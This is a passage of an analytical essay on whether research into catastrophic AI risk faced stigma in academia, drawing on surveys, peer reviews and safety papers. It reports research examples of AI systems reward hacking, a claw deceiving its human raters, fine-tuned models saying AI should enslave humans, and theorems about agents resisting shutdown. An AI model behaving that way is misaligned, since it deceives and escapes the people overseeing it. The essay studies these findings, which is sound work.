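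The ratings of how convincing each text was lack this benefit, since nobody can rate an essay before reading it. Russell's lead could easily be due to chance. Naqvi and colleagues also warn that statistically significant effects found in very small studies are likely to be exaggerated, so a striking result from groups of 22 would have needed just as much caution.

Another problem is that 24 people left before the final part of the survey. If sceptics gave up halfway through Aschenbrenner's scenario but finished the WIRED article, those who remained in his group would have been more sympathetic from the start, and his text would look more persuasive than it was.

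### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found a clear change in views, but among people who had chosen to come and hear the argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 audience members, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

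Participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies continued largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The increase looks large partly because participants chose from seven broad ranges, so the median could only jump from one range to the next. The average rose by 6 percentage points, and 61% of participants did not change their answer.

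Before the talk, the audience's estimate was already ten times the median in surveys of AI researchers, and only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him.

People who knew little about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, a further analysis of Gates's interviews, found weak evidence of the same pattern, with researchers new to AI safety perhaps more likely to report a lasting effect. If this pattern is real, presentation matters most when a researcher first encounters the argument.

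### The missing experiment

After Gates and Burns published their ranking, a reader suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, so that Cotra's essay would appear under a respected machine-learning researcher's name. Gates agreed that an author's standing probably mattered, but doubted that they had the time, money or access to researchers to test it. Nobody seems to have run that test since.

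A better experiment would use a single text, such as the paper on the warehouse robot, and vary the author's name and the stated motive independently. Each reader would get one of the four versions at random. The named author would be either a machine-learning professor or a researcher at a safety non-profit funded by effective altruists. Readers would then score the soundness of the paper's experiment from 1 to 5. The scores below are invented.

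| Named author | Introduction about reliable robots | Introduction about preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning professor | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Researcher at a safety non-profit | 3.8 | 3.3 |

With these scores, readers would be tolerating talk of extinction from a professor but penalising it from someone they associate with a movement, which would be good evidence of stigma by association. If the professor's extinction version also scored 3.3, readers would be penalising the motive, whoever expressed it. If both of the non-profit researcher's versions scored 3.3, readers would be penalising the affiliation.

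About 500 readers would be enough to detect an overall penalty of 0.3 points for either the name or the motive, because every reader counts in both comparisons. Detecting a penalty for the combination would take more readers, because that penalty is a difference between two differences. It would take about 720 readers to detect the half-point effect in the table and about 2,000 to detect an effect of 0.3 points.

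Field got 87 usable responses from 1,090 emails. At that rate, recruiting 500 readers would take more than 6,000 invitations, and recruiting 720 would take about 9,000. That is a lot of work but not impossible, since 2,778 AI researchers answered the large expert survey of 2023. The experimenters could also ask all the readers to score an unrelated paper first, to measure how harshly each one marks. If those scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the later ones, the experiment would need about 375 readers instead of 500.

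Putting a false name on a paper would deceive readers and could annoy the person named. The experimenters could avoid this by finding an unpublished paper that a professor and a non-profit researcher had written together, and showing each reader only one of the names. If the two authors cared about both reliability and extinction, each introduction would be honest as well.

They would also need to check that their readers were paying attention. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on whether humanlike descriptions of AI affect people's views, includes an extra set of alarming articles to check that one reading session can shift opinions. In the robot experiment, a fifth version with an obvious flaw in its method would serve as a similar check. If readers gave the flawed version the same score for soundness as the others, their scores would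 provide little evidence about stigma.

The experimenters should measure more than scores. They could ask whether readers would advise a doctoral student to work on the topic, and check six months later who has downloaded the code or cited the paper. Many more of Gates's interviewees reported a lasting effect on their beliefs than reported doing something new at work, so a favourable answer may not lead to action.

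## Did experiment-first work avoid the stigma?

In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of safety problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could start on at once. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from the poor design of real AI systems. They used an office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

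- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot switches off its own vision so that it no longer sees any mess, a relative of the robot that keeps reshelving one parcel.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to check every decision.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
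- **Distributional shift:** habits that were safe in an office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues also explained why they had left out the more extreme scenarios that public discussion had focused on, in which superintelligent agents have badly specified goals. They thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to vague speculation. They did not say the scenarios were wrong, and they expected the same problems to matter more as AI became more capable. Under side effects, they mentioned research on whether an AI would let people switch it off.

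This approach gave researchers problems, such as avoiding side effects, that a doctoral student can work on without having any opinion about extinction. A designer could subtract a penalty, λ*d*(*s*, *s*₀), from the robot's reward, where *s*₀ is the state of the office at the start, *s* is its present state, *d* measures the difference between them and λ scales the penalty. This gives the robot a reason to leave the vase alone, but also a reason to stop anyone else from moving a chair, because *d* rises no matter who makes the change. The designer could instead compare the office with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is itself harmful if the robot is holding up a heavy box.

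*Concrete Problems* circulated as a preprint, so its popularity does not show how conference reviewers would have treated it. It also came from researchers with more standing in machine learning than Bostrom had, which would have helped them whatever framing they chose.

### Engineers and philosophers

Steinhardt, one of the six, later described two approaches to AI risk in *More is different for AI*, which introduces the series of posts that did best with Gates and Burns's readers. Engineers start from failures in existing systems that are already serious or could become so. Philosophers start from very advanced systems and use thought experiments, such as Bostrom's AI that cares only about making paperclips. Both groups expect badly chosen objectives to cause trouble, but an engineer would cite Facebook's recommender system and a philosopher would cite *Superintelligence*. They disagree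 more about robustness. A philosopher tends to assume more data will fix the errors of self-driving cars, and worries instead about tasks for which people could never provide the right data.

According to Steinhardt, committed engineers think the philosophers are "fundamentally confused and ungrounded", while committed philosophers think most engineering work has little to do with long-term safety. Steinhardt, an insider, guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher had about 0% sympathy for the philosophical approach. He had started out mostly on the engineers' side, but came to think that researchers underrated thought experiments, because some important failures will not be visible in any existing system.

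A reader of *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, another post in the series, asked for evidence that philosophers had predicted anything better than engineers had. Someone, apparently Steinhardt, replied that each approach had its own strengths, estimated that machine learning defaults to 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and recommended a split closer to half and half. If that estimate is roughly right, a mainly philosophical paper would struggle at a machine-learning conference whatever its subject, so the fact that papers about catastrophe struggle there is not enough to show a stigma.

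Shortly before he began these posts, Steinhardt took the engineering approach himself in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), written with Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and John Schulman. They grouped the field's problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which includes using machine learning to improve cybersecurity and institutional decisions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this definition of safety was wider than that of Amodei and colleagues. The wider definition made it easier for more researchers to enter the field, but it also meant that more of their existing work counted as safety.

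### Experiments

In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* at NeurIPS. They wanted to train systems to do tasks whose reward is hard to write down, such as a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, and the robot learned to behave in ways that scored well. It needed about 900 comparisons to learn the backflip.

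In their introduction, Christiano and colleagues connected the difficulty of specifying rewards to concerns about misalignment, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell, before moving on to their method. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2017, so mentioning *Superintelligence* once evidently did not prevent its acceptance.

Goal misgeneralisation took longer to reach a conference. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued, without experiments, that a system could learn a goal that matched the intended one during training but diverged from it later. Lauro Langosco, Krueger and colleagues then produced examples, published at ICML in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, they trained an agent on a video game in which it had to collect a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully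 but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They considered this concerning because a competent system with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that merely breaks down.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the user had not requested and the assistant did not mention. The model began to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples had asked for the flaws, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggested that the model had picked up the apparent intention behind the code, not just a habit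 of writing insecure code.

In their slides, Betley and colleagues called this "a coincidental discovery". They presented it at ICML 2025 as a spotlight poster and a talk, and in January 2026 *Nature* published a longer version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). Its abstract ends with a call for a "mature science of alignment" that could predict such effects, and does not mention extinction. An interest in catastrophe is still visible in the affiliations, which include Truthful AI, a safety non-profit in Berkeley, and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

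*Nature* also published the referees' reports, under the title *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. One referee recommended acceptance and called the question of how models acquire values that conflict with ours "extremely important". Another found the observations original but "of questionable significance". This referee wanted proof that the effect occurred in other fields and said that without it, the effect's generality "remains speculative". The referee also thought the word "emergent" was hype that misused a term from the study of complex systems, and complained that Betley and colleagues described the models too much like people.

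The work still faced the charge of speculation, but the charge now concerned something researchers could test. Other groups had already trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips, and found that the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a further test, in which researchers trained a model on numbers generated by a misaligned one. The trained model could become misaligned too, even when the researchers had first removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

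The sceptical referee also proposed a competing explanation, which, like the evidence against it, had nothing to do with LessWrong. Earlier work had found that a language model's refusals depend largely on a single pattern in its internal activity, so narrow training might simply weaken that pattern. Betley and colleagues had compared their models with others trained to comply with harmful requests. The models trained to comply did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while the models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests. This counts against the referee's explanation but doesn't establish the right one.

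### Theorems about power

NeurIPS accepted *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which rests on mathematical proofs about agents that avoid shutdown. Conferences therefore did not simply accept experiments and reject arguments.

Suppose a program can accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or carry on and later choose among three others. We don't know its goal, and each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, so carrying on is the best choice for three goals out of four. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, it would be the best choice for 99 goals out of 100. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result for environments with certain symmetries, assuming the program always chooses perfectly. When it also cares enough about the distant future, it tends to move towards positions that keep more final outcomes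 open.

Turner and colleagues opened their abstract by noting that some researchers "speculate" that intelligent agents would seek resources and power, while others reply that such agents need not have human-like instincts. They offered a formal theory to clarify the dispute, and presented their theorems as a remedy for speculation, much as the experimental papers presented their data. In 2022 NeurIPS also accepted a follow-up whose abstract warned that some training methods might eventually produce real agents that seek power over humans.

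In 2023 Alex Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his forum post about the original result, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His main complaint was that it gave a very unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. A reward changes how a system behaves, but the trained system need not aim to maximise it, let alone do so perfectly. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* he regretted having misdirected thousands of hours of work on such theorems, though he still worried about misuse of AI by governments and about the concentration of power. The proofs had made the argument academically respectable, and NeurIPS had accepted the paper, but Turner, its lead author, came to think it told us almost nothing about real AI.

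### A paper that was too speculative for one conference

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) contained no new experiments or theorems. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, first posted it on an effective altruism forum in 2022, saying it "translates previous arguments about misalignment into the context of deep learning". The three argued that human-level AI trained like today's models could learn to deceive people for reward, form goals that extended well beyond its training, and seek power to achieve them.

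They supported each step with examples from existing systems. In one, people trained a simulated claw to grasp a ball by rewarding it based on what they saw through a camera. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The example came from the 2017 work on human preferences, so an experiment designed to solve an engineering problem had become evidence for an argument about loss of control.

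In spring 2023 ICML rejected the paper. According to Ngo, the conference told him and his co-authors that their main concerns were too "speculative", and that the paper was "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". His words are preserved in a hostile forum thread, *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a blogger's review of the paper, adds that the reviewers had liked it and the chair overruled them. Both accounts probably come from Ngo, who had reason to be annoyed by the rejection.

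The thread itself is a good example of ridicule. The person who started it called the paper a set of "science fiction-inspired religious myths" and said that Ngo had merely restated them in machine-learning jargon. Another participant thought the point of gatekeepers was to keep the barbarians out. But the forum existed to mock rationalists, and we cannot tell whether any of these people reviewed papers for ICML.

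The chair's reason was closer to a rule about method. ICML's criteria for that year, as the thread quotes them, included the degree to which authors had "objectively established" their results, a standard that almost any forecast fails. But Ngo pointed out that ICML allowed position papers, which argue for a view and usually contain no new results. If the chair accepted position papers on other subjects with as little evidence, the decision would look more like a penalty for this paper's subject. In 2024 ICML opened a separate track for position papers, which suggests the organisers knew its ordinary criteria suited such papers badly.

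The same blogger thought the paper was good and deserved academic discussion, but wasn't convinced that AI systems would acquire goals broad enough to threaten civilisation. Ngo and his co-authors had pointed out that humans evolved to want the approval of their neighbours and now sometimes want the approval of the whole world, but this is a single example. The blogger added that a good father wants some resources for his children, but not an unlimited amount. A chair can reasonably call an argument speculative if its most important step rests on an analogy.

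ICLR accepted the paper for its 2024 conference, after one sentence in the abstract had changed. The earlier abstract included the claim that misaligned AI "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world", and Ngo's September 2023 preprint still had that sentence. The abstract that ICLR published ends more mildly, with the claim that such systems would be hard to align and might look aligned when they were not. The milder wording may not explain the acceptance, because the conference, the reviewers and the available evidence had all changed too, as had the mood in the field after the extinction statement came out between the two decisions. Two committees judging the same paper in the same week might also have disagreed, as committees sometimes did in the NeurIPS experiment of 2014.

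### A reviewer who raised a score

A better comparison comes from the public reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In that paper, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that leaving something a person values out of an AI's objective can leave her arbitrarily badly off. For example, suppose she values two things, *a* and *b*, that compete for a fixed budget, and her utility is log *a* + log *b*. If she tells the machine only about *a*, it will spend as much as it can on *a* and push *b* towards zero. Log *b* then falls without limit, and so does her utility. NeurIPS accepted the paper, which had no experiments.

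Of the four reviewers, only the fourth objected to the subject. The reviewer wrote, "I fundamentally disagree with the setup of the problem", objecting that it assumed an AI that could do any task. The reviewer argued that no such system existed, that perhaps none ever would, and that engineers build systems for specific tasks and test their objectives before using them. The reviewer found the paper well written and thought the proofs looked correct, but rated its significance low. After Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offered to reframe the work, the reviewer raised the score because the paper might now "feel more grounded in a near-term problem".

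Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had not changed the theorems or added an experiment, so the framing alone apparently changed the score. But the reviewer had objected to the paper's significance, not its soundness, for a reason that would apply to any paper about general-purpose machines. With the near-term framing, they also made a different claim about what the theorems were useful for, which the reviewer found more believable. The change in score is therefore evidence that framing affects scores, but weaker evidence of stigma.

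The first reviewer also welcomed the promise of near-term examples, but thought NeurIPS shouldn't require them because "long-term safety work should be publishable in Neurips too". This reviewer raised the score to 7 mainly because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had agreed to simplify the mathematics. The second reviewer thought the model was poorly connected to earlier research. The third pointed out that a machine told to keep everything else constant would have to keep cutting back a growing tree, which is the difficulty with side effects that Amodei and colleagues had described four years earlier. One of the four reviewers therefore held the paper's long-term framing against it, and another explicitly defended that framing.

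### The framing or the evidence

Experiment-first work might have done well because it left out the talk of catastrophe that put people off, or because it supplied evidence that earlier arguments had lacked. The 2017 paper on human preferences and the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralisation fit both explanations, since both contain experimental data and little about catastrophe. Ngo's two decisions don't help distinguish between the explanations either, because too much changed between them.

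The reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* support the first explanation, at least for one reviewer, since only the framing changed. Emergent misalignment supports the second. A chatbot saying that AI should enslave humans closely resembles science fiction, yet *Nature* printed that result in the abstract, and the sceptical referee objected to the word "emergent" rather than to the enslavement example. In 2023 an ICML chair had rejected a paper by Ngo and his co-authors whose abstract raised the possibility, in much more sober language, that humans might lose control. If resemblance to science fiction were the main problem, the emergent misalignment paper should have had the worse reception. The main difference seems to be that Betley and colleagues reported behaviour they had observed, while Ngo and his co-authors were making a prediction.

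Two or three eventful years separate the papers, which weakens this comparison because researchers may have become more used to the subject. Turner's paper helps here because it dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. It was openly about power-seeking and shutdown and contained no striking data, but NeurIPS accepted it on the strength of its proofs. These cases fit the second explanation better, provided that proofs count as evidence, though the framing still made a small difference.

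All these papers were eventually published, however. A list like this would omit any papers that a stigma kept out, as well as those that nobody bothered to write. ICLR could help with part of this problem because it also publishes the reviews of papers it rejects. An analyst could collect submissions without experiments or proofs, some about loss of control and some about other distant prospects, such as machine consciousness, and count how often reviewers called each kind speculative. If the rates were 60% for loss of control and 55% for the other topics, reviewers would mostly be applying a general rule. If they were 60% and 20%, reviewers would be reacting to the subject itself, although the analyst would still have to check whether the papers on loss of control made bolder claims.

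### What the paper counts include

Safety research has grown quickly, but the totals depend on what people count. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found roughly 30,000 articles related to AI safety from 2017 to 2022, about 2% of all AI research, and the annual number roughly quadrupled. *Whose Safety?* counted 2,182 papers at conferences from 2020 to 2025, and Bareis and colleagues found only 81 articles mainly about existential risk. The widest count is hundreds of times larger than the narrowest, mostly because it includes work on subjects such as robustness, privacy and interpretability.

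Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed nearly 400 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They found much work on practical problems with current systems, including research on attacks that fool a model and on ways to understand what a model is doing. They concluded that researchers should not treat AI safety as mainly about existential risk, because doing so could exclude people who come to safety from other directions, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt the extinction argument against safety measures in general.

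This fits the idea that academia accepted experiment-first work, but it doesn't show how much of that work was motivated by concern about catastrophe. A researcher who studies how stickers on a road sign fool a self-driving car may never have thought about superintelligence. Another may do the same experiment because she expects a superintelligent system to exploit similar weaknesses, but leave that reason out of the paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would see two papers on robustness. Concern about catastrophe could therefore be very common in this literature or quite rare, and we could only find out by asking the researchers.

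### Working on what is publishable

If reviewers reward measurable failures, researchers will tend to study failures they can measure, whether or not those matter most. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a large literature, while side effects and reward hacking had much less. A student who needs to publish soon has an obvious reason to prefer the first two. Turner's experience suggests that theorists face a similar temptation, since he had chosen a version of the problem he could prove things about.

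Some alignment researchers think the drift is worse than a change of emphasis. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a forum post, argues that arguments about the dangers of human-level AI concern a different kind of system from today's models. If so, experiments on today's models would provide little evidence for or against those arguments, whether the results were reassuring or, like Betley's, alarming. This may be right, but it makes the arguments hard to test until the dangerous system exists, which is much of what academics had disliked about them.

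Steinhardt disagreed. He wanted more thought experiments, but argued that findings from well-chosen experiments had generalised surprisingly far, so current systems could teach us a lot about later ones. Emergent misalignment lends his argument some support. The effect was nearly absent in weaker recent models, appeared about 20% of the time in GPT-4o and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. Comparing models of increasing ability could have revealed this trend, but anyone who tested only the weakest would have concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

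### Safetywashing

Researchers can also relabel ordinary progress as safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues tested for this by asking whether models that do better on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They combined models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark:

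ρ = 1 − 6Σ*D*² / *n*(*n*² − 1)

Here *n* is the number of models and *D* is the difference between a model's rank on capability and its rank on safety. Suppose five models rank the same on both, except that the top two swap places. Then Σ*D*² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, so the safety benchmark adds almost nothing to what the capability score already shows. If the ranks differed more and Σ*D*² were 14, ρ would be only 0.3.

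Ren and colleagues found correlations of about 0.8 between model capability and scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A company could therefore raise both scores by building a bigger model and then claim to have made its AI safer. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which a model can lie and harm others to win, the correlation was negative, so more capable models tended to behave worse. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on measures like this one, which do not improve automatically as models grow.

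A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capabilities. A model that stops repeating falsehoods because it knows more is safer to ask for medical advice. The correlation matters when deciding whether the problem needs special attention, since companies will improve capabilities anyway. It also describes differences between models, so a researcher can keep it from confusing the results by comparing versions of the same model. Betley and colleagues used both TruthfulQA and MACHIAVELLI, but they compared GPT-4o models with different extra training, so differences in size cannot explain what they found.

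The work on human preferences is the most awkward case. Amodei, Christiano and their colleagues developed the method partly to address misalignment, and it then helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell. Some critics within AI safety think it contributed to the race it was meant to make safer. Christiano replied in 2023 that companies would have found something similar before long, and that researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study where it fails. Both points are plausible, but we can't check the first, and anyone who helped create a technology might say the same about it.

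### Leaving out the motive

If an author studies robot reliability because she fears extinction, a paper that mentions only reliability may not be fully candid. Readers use a stated motive to judge why she chose the problem and how widely she means the results to apply. A colleague who learns the real motive from a podcast may also wonder what else she left out, and conclude that people with her views are not open about them. In Goffman's terms, she has chosen to remain "discreditable", meaning that her stigma is hidden but could be discovered, and being found out could harm her more than stating her motive would have.

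The person who started the thread about Ngo accused him of something like this, calling his use of machine-learning language "a neat rhetorical trick". That was unfair, because the abstract said plainly that humans might lose control of the world. It is also hard to accuse Amodei and colleagues of this, because they told readers which scenarios they were leaving out and why.

Most papers omit the deeper motives behind the research, and few readers mind. A biologist who studies a tumour because her father died of it does not have to say so, since her motive has no bearing on whether her results are sound. The objection to omitting a motive is stronger when the motive affects what the results mean. If a researcher picks a toy problem only because she thinks it resembles the behaviour of a superintelligent system, readers need to know that so they can challenge the comparison. The objection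 is stronger still if she tells a funder that her project is about extinction and tells reviewers that it is about warehouse robots. In most cases a sentence and a citation in the introduction would be enough to disclose the motive, as in the 2017 paper on human preferences.

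## Is the doubt that remains among researchers stigma or disagreement?

Experiments and proofs got research on misaligned AI into the main conferences, but many AI researchers still doubt that AI could end humanity. In Field's survey, 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Some of this doubt may be left over from the years of ridicule, and some may come from researchers who considered the argument and found it weak. Two large surveys of researchers' beliefs seem at first to contradict each other.

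### How likely researchers think extinction is

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. The fourth set of results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives the main figures and dates the responses to December 2024.

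| Survey | Respondents | Year by which high-level machine intelligence is as likely as not | Median chance of extinction or something similarly bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 AI Impacts asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction. It later added questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the most general of these, and Kestin and Soares report a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high estimates. In 2024 the median was 10% and the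 mean 18.3%.

The median doubled, but opinion may have barely changed. People mostly answer such questions in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. If 49 of 100 researchers say 10% and the rest say 5%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if two who said 5% switch to 10%. According to AI Impacts, between a third and a half of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the question. In 2024, 51% did. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10% between the two surveys, so the 2024 respondents may have been the more worried researchers.

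The answers also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts gives each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, all printed in full in its *FAQ*. One covers any advance in AI, one covers only people's inability to control AI, and one covers only the next hundred years. The last two cover part of what the first does, so the answers to them should be no higher. Yet in 2023 one of these narrower versions had a median of 10%, against 5% for the general one. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers are clearly rough guesses.

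In a separate forecasting study, people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages. Grace doubts that this effect explains her results, arguing that someone with a one-in-a-million chance in mind would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also found that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

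Opinion on safety research has changed more clearly. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, 47% of researchers wanted it to have a higher priority, and by 2024 the figure was 72%. AI Impacts says it has kept its questions almost identical. If so, its definition of safety research still mentions long-term existential risks. Zhang and colleagues left those risks out of their definition in 2019, and 68% of their respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Mentioning existential risk therefore doesn't seem to put many researchers off now, and it may never have done.

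### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different impression. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the team at University College London surveyed people who had posted AI papers online. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
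|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

A few related answers appear under other headings, including 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient systems and 1.0% about the loss of human agency. An answer could count under up to three headings, so these two headings and the last two rows of the table together cover at most 10.4% of answers.

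Both surveys can be right. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity this century and be almost certain that criminals will use it for fraud and blackmail within two years. AI Impacts would record her 5%. If the UCL team asked for her biggest worry, she might well say misuse, because it is close and nearly certain, and because her own work on synthetic voices could make it worse.

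She may not be inconsistent in worrying more about fraud, even though a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which is far worse. Few people decide what to worry about by multiplying, and many give more thought to problems they can do something about. Her 5% may also be less a settled belief than a way of saying that she can't rule extinction out.

AI Impacts found the same pattern within a single group. In 2024, 83% of its respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, according to Portfolio. Only 46% said the same about powerful AI with badly chosen goals, although the median respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome.

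In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam of the UCL team answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". She is right that extinction is not most researchers' main concern. But the survey question allowed only one answer, so it can't show that researchers are unconcerned about the risks they didn't name. By the same reasoning, they would be unconcerned about misinformation, which only 8.8% named.

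The UCL survey also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, is inevitable; 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and less likely to worry most about hype (2% against 10%). We would expect this pattern if doubt about the risk came from doubt about the technology.

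Karanam adds that about 3% of respondents in both universities and industry named existential risk. If university culture had taught academics to dismiss the danger, we might expect fewer academics than company staff to name it, though company staff have their own reasons to play it down. Respondents' colleagues could not see their answers, so embarrassment is a poor explanation for the low figure. The old association with films does appear in some answers. One person who was worried about armies and "profit-hungry corporations" added that they did not mean a rogue AI like HAL 9000 or Skynet.

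Many experts think AI could cause disasters short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nothing changed. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single hurricane can cost that much, so an expert could call a risk catastrophic without expecting mass death or a loss of human control.

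### Who answered and who refused

Most researchers answered neither survey. The UCL team invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4%. If worried people are more likely to answer, surveys like these overstate how worried the field is. For example, if researchers who put the risk of extinction at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they could make up 51% of respondents, as they did in 2024, while being 34% of the field.

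AI Impacts tried to keep people's views on AI risk from affecting who took its survey. In 2023 its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman machines. Their median estimate of the risk was also 5%, so a high response rate among committed safety researchers cannot explain that figure.

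But researchers who thought the whole subject silly might have refused to take part, so they would be missing from that group as well. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons. Only 12 responded, and two of them cited the likely effects of such research, such as drawing attention away from present problems.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had associated doomsday scenarios with science fiction in 2015, read the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to answer. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that for some questions respondents had to assume that people will eventually build high-level machine intelligence. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the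 questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

These are reasonable criticisms that could apply to a survey on any subject. Mitchell's is probably the most damaging, since adding ethics researchers might well lower the figures. Dietterich's point about assumptions applies less to the general question about extinction, which refers only to "future AI advances", so a researcher who thinks high-level machine intelligence is impossible can answer 0%.

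The article also discussed AI Impacts' funding, some of it from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism. That is a good reason to check the questions and the sampling, which AI Impacts publishes in enough detail for anyone to do, but not to reject the answers if the method holds up. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told the magazine that effective altruism's reputation was deteriorating, but this has no bearing on how 2,778 people answered. Grace said she could "probably denounce EA or something", and added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction. Few people who run surveys have to offer this kind of proof, which suggests that some critics were judging her by her associations.

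O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because they think it treats researchers as prophets and hides how uncertain they are. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but replies that governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway, and that the survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

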